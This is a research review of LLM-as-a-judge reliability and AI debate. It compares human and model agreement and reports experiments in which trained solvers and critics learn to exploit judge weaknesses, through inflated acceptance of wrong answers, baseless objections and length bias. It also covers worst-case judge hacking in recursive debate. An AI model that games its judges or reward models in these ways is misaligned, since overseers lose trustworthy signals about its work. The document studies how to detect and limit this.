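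Other studies of chatbot answers are compatible with either case. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people agreed with one another 81 percent of the time, excluding ties. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites only 66 percent for AlpacaFarm, another collection of human preferences. Han and Kim's data have only one vote per comparison, so nobody can calculate how often people would agree on those comparisons.

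Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) show how much this benchmark matters in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They measured how well judges agreed with human annotators on two datasets, and how well the annotators agreed with one another.

| Dataset | Best model judge's kappa with people | Kappa among people |
|---|---|---|
| PandaLM (pairs of answers on many subjects) | 0.753 | 0.920 |
| Judge's Verdict (answers to technical questions) | 0.620 | 0.562 |

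The last column shows that the best judge is well below human level on PandaLM and slightly above it on the technical questions, although without that column the judge seems to do better on PandaLM. Human agreement on PandaLM may be high partly because Yang and colleagues removed the pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

A judge can agree with people more closely than they agree with each other without being better than people as a group. If people share an opinion but each departs from it at random, a judge that always followed the shared opinion would have a kappa with each person equal to the square root of the kappa between two people. On the technical questions, that would be √0.562, or about 0.75. The best judge's kappa of 0.620 is above a typical annotator's 0.562 but well below 0.75.

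People can also disagree with themselves. Feng and colleagues tested whether judges keep the same preference when two answers swap places. In their harder test, one model had written all the answers, so the answers were about as similar in quality as speeches by two copies of one debater. People's verdicts were inconsistent for 33 percent of pairs on complex tasks, although each comparison took 10.4 minutes on average. The best models were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

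Feng and colleagues conclude that human labels may not be a reliable standard, and propose rating judges by their consistency. Their measures also penalize a judge that prefers one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. These tests need no human labels and can detect an erratic judge, but they miss a consistent bias. A judge that always picked the longer answer would pass them.

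### Asking more people about the same comparison

New votes on the same answers would show whether Han and Kim's three judges share a bias or were compared with a lot of unusual votes. All three disagreed with the voter in about 370 comparisons. Researchers could show each of these to a new person who doesn't know the earlier verdicts. If unusual votes fully explain the disagreement, and v and e have the values used above, the new person will side with the judges about 74 percent of the time. If shared bias fully explains it, the new person will side with the original voter almost every time. A result in between would suggest a mixture.

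One new vote per comparison wouldn't be enough to interpret such a mixture. If the new voters sided with the judges half the time, the judges could be biased in half of the comparisons and the original voters unusual in the other half, or readers could be evenly divided about every pair. With five new votes per comparison, the first case would produce mostly lopsided results and the second mostly three-to-two splits. If readers are evenly divided, the answer is a matter of taste, and neither the judges nor the original voter made a mistake.

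Researchers would also need new votes on a random sample of all the comparisons. The 370 are a biased selection, partly because an unusual vote can put a comparison in that group. A random sample would show how often two voters normally agree, and so how high a kappa to expect from a model judge. The new voters should resemble the original ones. If experts preferred the judges' choices, that could be because experts vote differently from ordinary users, rather than because there was a problem with the original votes.

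Even many ratings show only what most people prefer. The GPT-2 speeches have 15 ratings each, but those don't establish whether people were too generous or the AI judges too harsh. Researchers could learn more by checking speeches for verifiable errors, such as contradictions and misstated facts, and then seeing which judges, human or AI, give lower scores when those errors appear.

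## Whether a judge stays reliable when debaters are trained to win

A judge swap compares judges on debates that already exist. If a judge's verdicts are then used to reward debaters in training, the debates change, because training makes debaters more likely to repeat whatever won. As a result, a bias that affected too few debates to show up in the swap can end up deciding most debates after training.

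Here is an example with invented numbers. A person and a model each judge ordinary debates correctly 90 percent of the time. One kind of misleading argument appears in 1 percent of debates. It doesn't affect the person's accuracy, but it lowers the model's to 40 percent in those debates. Overall, the model is right in 0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 40 = 89.5 percent of debates. In a test of 200 debates, it would make about one more mistake than the person. If training leads debaters to use the argument in 80 percent of debates, the model's accuracy falls to 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50 percent, while the person's stays at 90 percent.

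Training can also make a small bias matter more. A judge's slight preference for longer speeches does little harm when all the speeches are about the same length, but a debater trained to win can learn to exploit it by adding words.

### How far a judge can slip

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this kind of change without debate. Small models were trained on school mathematics problems, and their reward depended on the probability a judge model assigned to their answer being correct. The judge was never given the correct answer and didn't change during training. The table shows how often each of five judges accepted wrong answers from the smallest model, with each judge's cutoff set so that it accepted 80 percent of right answers at the start of training.

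| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% |

On separate test problems, the share of answers that Qwen2.5-3B accepted rose from 57 to 91 percent, while the share that were right fell from 33 to 25 percent. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in the test before training generally lost less reliability, but the test didn't predict how much they would lose.

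Some of the accepted mistakes were simple. Qwen2.5-7B approved a solution that correctly calculated 5, 8 and 28 but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. An opponent could have pointed out this error, which is why one would expect debate to protect a judge.

### Choosing the most persuasive argument

Early evidence was encouraging. Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a model judge rated most convincing. As the debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, where a persuasive adviser with the wrong answer has no opponent. In a debate, both sides improve, and the side with the right answer has better evidence to work with.

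The result for debate also held for judges that had played no part in choosing the arguments, so it didn't depend only on the quirks of one model. People scored 88 percent on debates whose arguments a model had selected this way. The selection clearly didn't make the debates useless to people, though the score doesn't show whether it helped them.

This was selection among outputs, which puts less pressure on a judge than training does. Suppose that one argument in 100 contains a trick that always works. A batch of 16 will include at least one such argument about 15 percent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁶), so selection raises the trick's frequency from 1 to 15 percent but no higher. Training changes the debater itself, so a trick that wins on one question can spread to others until nearly every argument contains it.

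In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment used selection to preview the effects of training with less compute. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Weaker models judged them. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critique reversed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. But on formal mathematical proofs, the rebuttal lowered accuracy.

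Choosing the strongest critiques instead of using ordinary ones made no clear difference. The group suggested that its selection might have been too weak for a better critic to matter. It also warned that selecting separately for each question can't reveal a trick that works on all of them.

### Whether a critic improves the reward

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic makes a weak judge's verdicts more accurate, and so more useful as rewards. They trained no models. One copy of a strong model answered a programming or logic problem, and a second copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the answer and argued for its view. The judge then labeled the answer right or wrong. When scoring these labels, the researchers weighted right and wrong answers equally, so a judge that approved everything would do badly.

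Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of debater and judge, although one of those gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The other two pairs showed no clear change. In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers than in consultancy and rejected about as many right ones. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting fewer wrong answers more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones, because accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

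The critic helped the judge on one programming task, in which the program had to build a tree, a branching network of points, whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and accepted a faulty program. The critic pointed out that the program would attempt a tree of three points with a total of 3, although the smallest possible total for three points is 5. The judge checked the arithmetic and rejected the program.

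A correct objection didn't help if the judge didn't check it. In another task, a critic noticed that a program failed when the input was zero, but the judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the objection by citing a special case that the program didn't contain. This judge had done real checking for 82 percent of its correct verdicts in consultancies but only 31 percent in debates. Elasky and colleagues also caution that better labels don't guarantee that a model trained on them will improve or stay robust.

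### What happened in training

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* found no significant gain in judge accuracy from training debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a gain on questions about stories hidden from the judge. Both experiments assigned each debater an answer to defend. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the solver chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, so the researchers could measure whether training made the solver more accurate as well as whether the judge stayed reliable.

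The solver and critic were the same model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers compared debate with two other methods, training on the judge's verdict alone and training on the correct answers.

| Source of the reward | Solver's highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

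Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between using the judge alone and using the correct answers. The larger benefit came later in training. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts depended less and less on which solutions were right. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. This matters because developers can't tell when to stop training if they have no correct answers to check against.

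Debate had this effect only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In earlier trials without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. The limit may leave a critic too little space to explain a subtle error.

Training also overrode the prompts' instructions. Under one prompt, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely did, because it earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution. Elasky and colleagues' critics were free to agree, but training with this reward would probably have stopped them from agreeing. Overriding the instructions could also be beneficial. Solvers told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problem correctly instead, because that was an easier way to win.

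Another test is relevant to the hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute. The researchers rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge. The researchers suspected that the judge changed its verdict too rarely, or judged too inconsistently, for the critic to learn much from it.

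Turning off the judge's reasoning and limiting its answers to 50 words made it easier to mislead. Letting the solver reply to the critic nearly restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge. A fixed critic, not trained alongside the solver, worked no better than no critic. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that ordinary critiques were enough. But training optimizes the solver much more strongly than selection does, so a fixed critic may fall behind only when the solver is trained.

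Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems. Its solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections and the judge got worse. A judge can be too unreliable to trust for a verdict and still be good enough to train a solver. For example, a judge that accepts 30 percent of right solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones rejects most right solutions, but still gives them six times the average reward of wrong ones.

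### Worst cases and juries

*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) examines a more basic weakness. In a recursive debate, the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until the judge has only one small claim to settle, as in the debate about counting primes. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper argues that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and that what matters is how the judge performs on the worst claims an opponent can steer the debate toward.

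Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a judge stays reliable when debaters are trained to win. Suppose a judge correctly settles 99 of every 100 small claims and always gets the other one wrong. The judge would be right 99 percent of the time if the claim that ends the debate were chosen at random, but always wrong if a dishonest debater could always steer the debate to the claim it misjudges.

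Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a diverse jury might reduce the danger. If a trick fools each of three judges 30 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, it fools a majority only 21.6 percent of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). If the judges always made the same errors, it would still fool them 30 percent of the time, and Voudouris and colleagues warn about such shared biases. Even a diverse jury might not stay reliable for long if debaters were rewarded for winning its verdict, because training would then favor whatever tricks worked on most of its members.

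Carro and colleagues found that discussion helped mixed panels of models but not uniform ones, which fits the argument for diversity. But they didn't test the most important part of that argument, because their debaters defended assigned claims and weren't trained to win over a panel.

### A judge swap before and after training

None of these training experiments reports human verdicts on its trained debaters. The closest evidence comes from debates that researchers selected using models and then showed to people. Khan and colleagues' judges did well on such debates, while Liu and colleagues' altered detective stories swayed people toward the manipulated side. Neither study shows how people would judge arguments that a debater had learned through thousands of rounds of reward.

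Researchers could test this by saving copies of the debaters before and after training. Both copies would debate the same new questions with known answers, and the researchers would choose equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each copy. People, the model that provided the rewards, and a model from another company would then judge all the debates. Each person would see a given question only once, in a debate randomly chosen from before or after training.

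The table gives invented results for a judge swap of this kind.

| Reward model's accuracy | People's accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% → 60% | 80% → 79% | The debaters exploit a weakness that people don't share |
| 80% → 60% | 80% → 61% | The debaters exploit a shared weakness, or the wrong solutions have become harder to spot |
| 80% → 80% | 80% → 65% | The debaters' new arguments mislead people but not the model |
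| 80% → 80% | 80% → 80% | Training hasn't made either judge less reliable |

The second result would need a follow-up. Kenton and colleagues paired solvers and critics from different stages of training to see which was improving, and the same method would work here. If people did worse whenever the trained critic took part, even when it criticized solutions from before training, the critic's persuasion would be the likely cause. If they did worse only with the new solutions, the researchers could compare these with solutions from a model trained on correct answers, which was not rewarded for pleasing a judge.

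The main expense would be the human verdicts. If each person judged one debate, an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80 to 70 percent would require about 290 people for each stage of training. The problems would also have to be ones the participants could follow. Checks at two or three stages of training would show whether the debaters were learning to mislead people.
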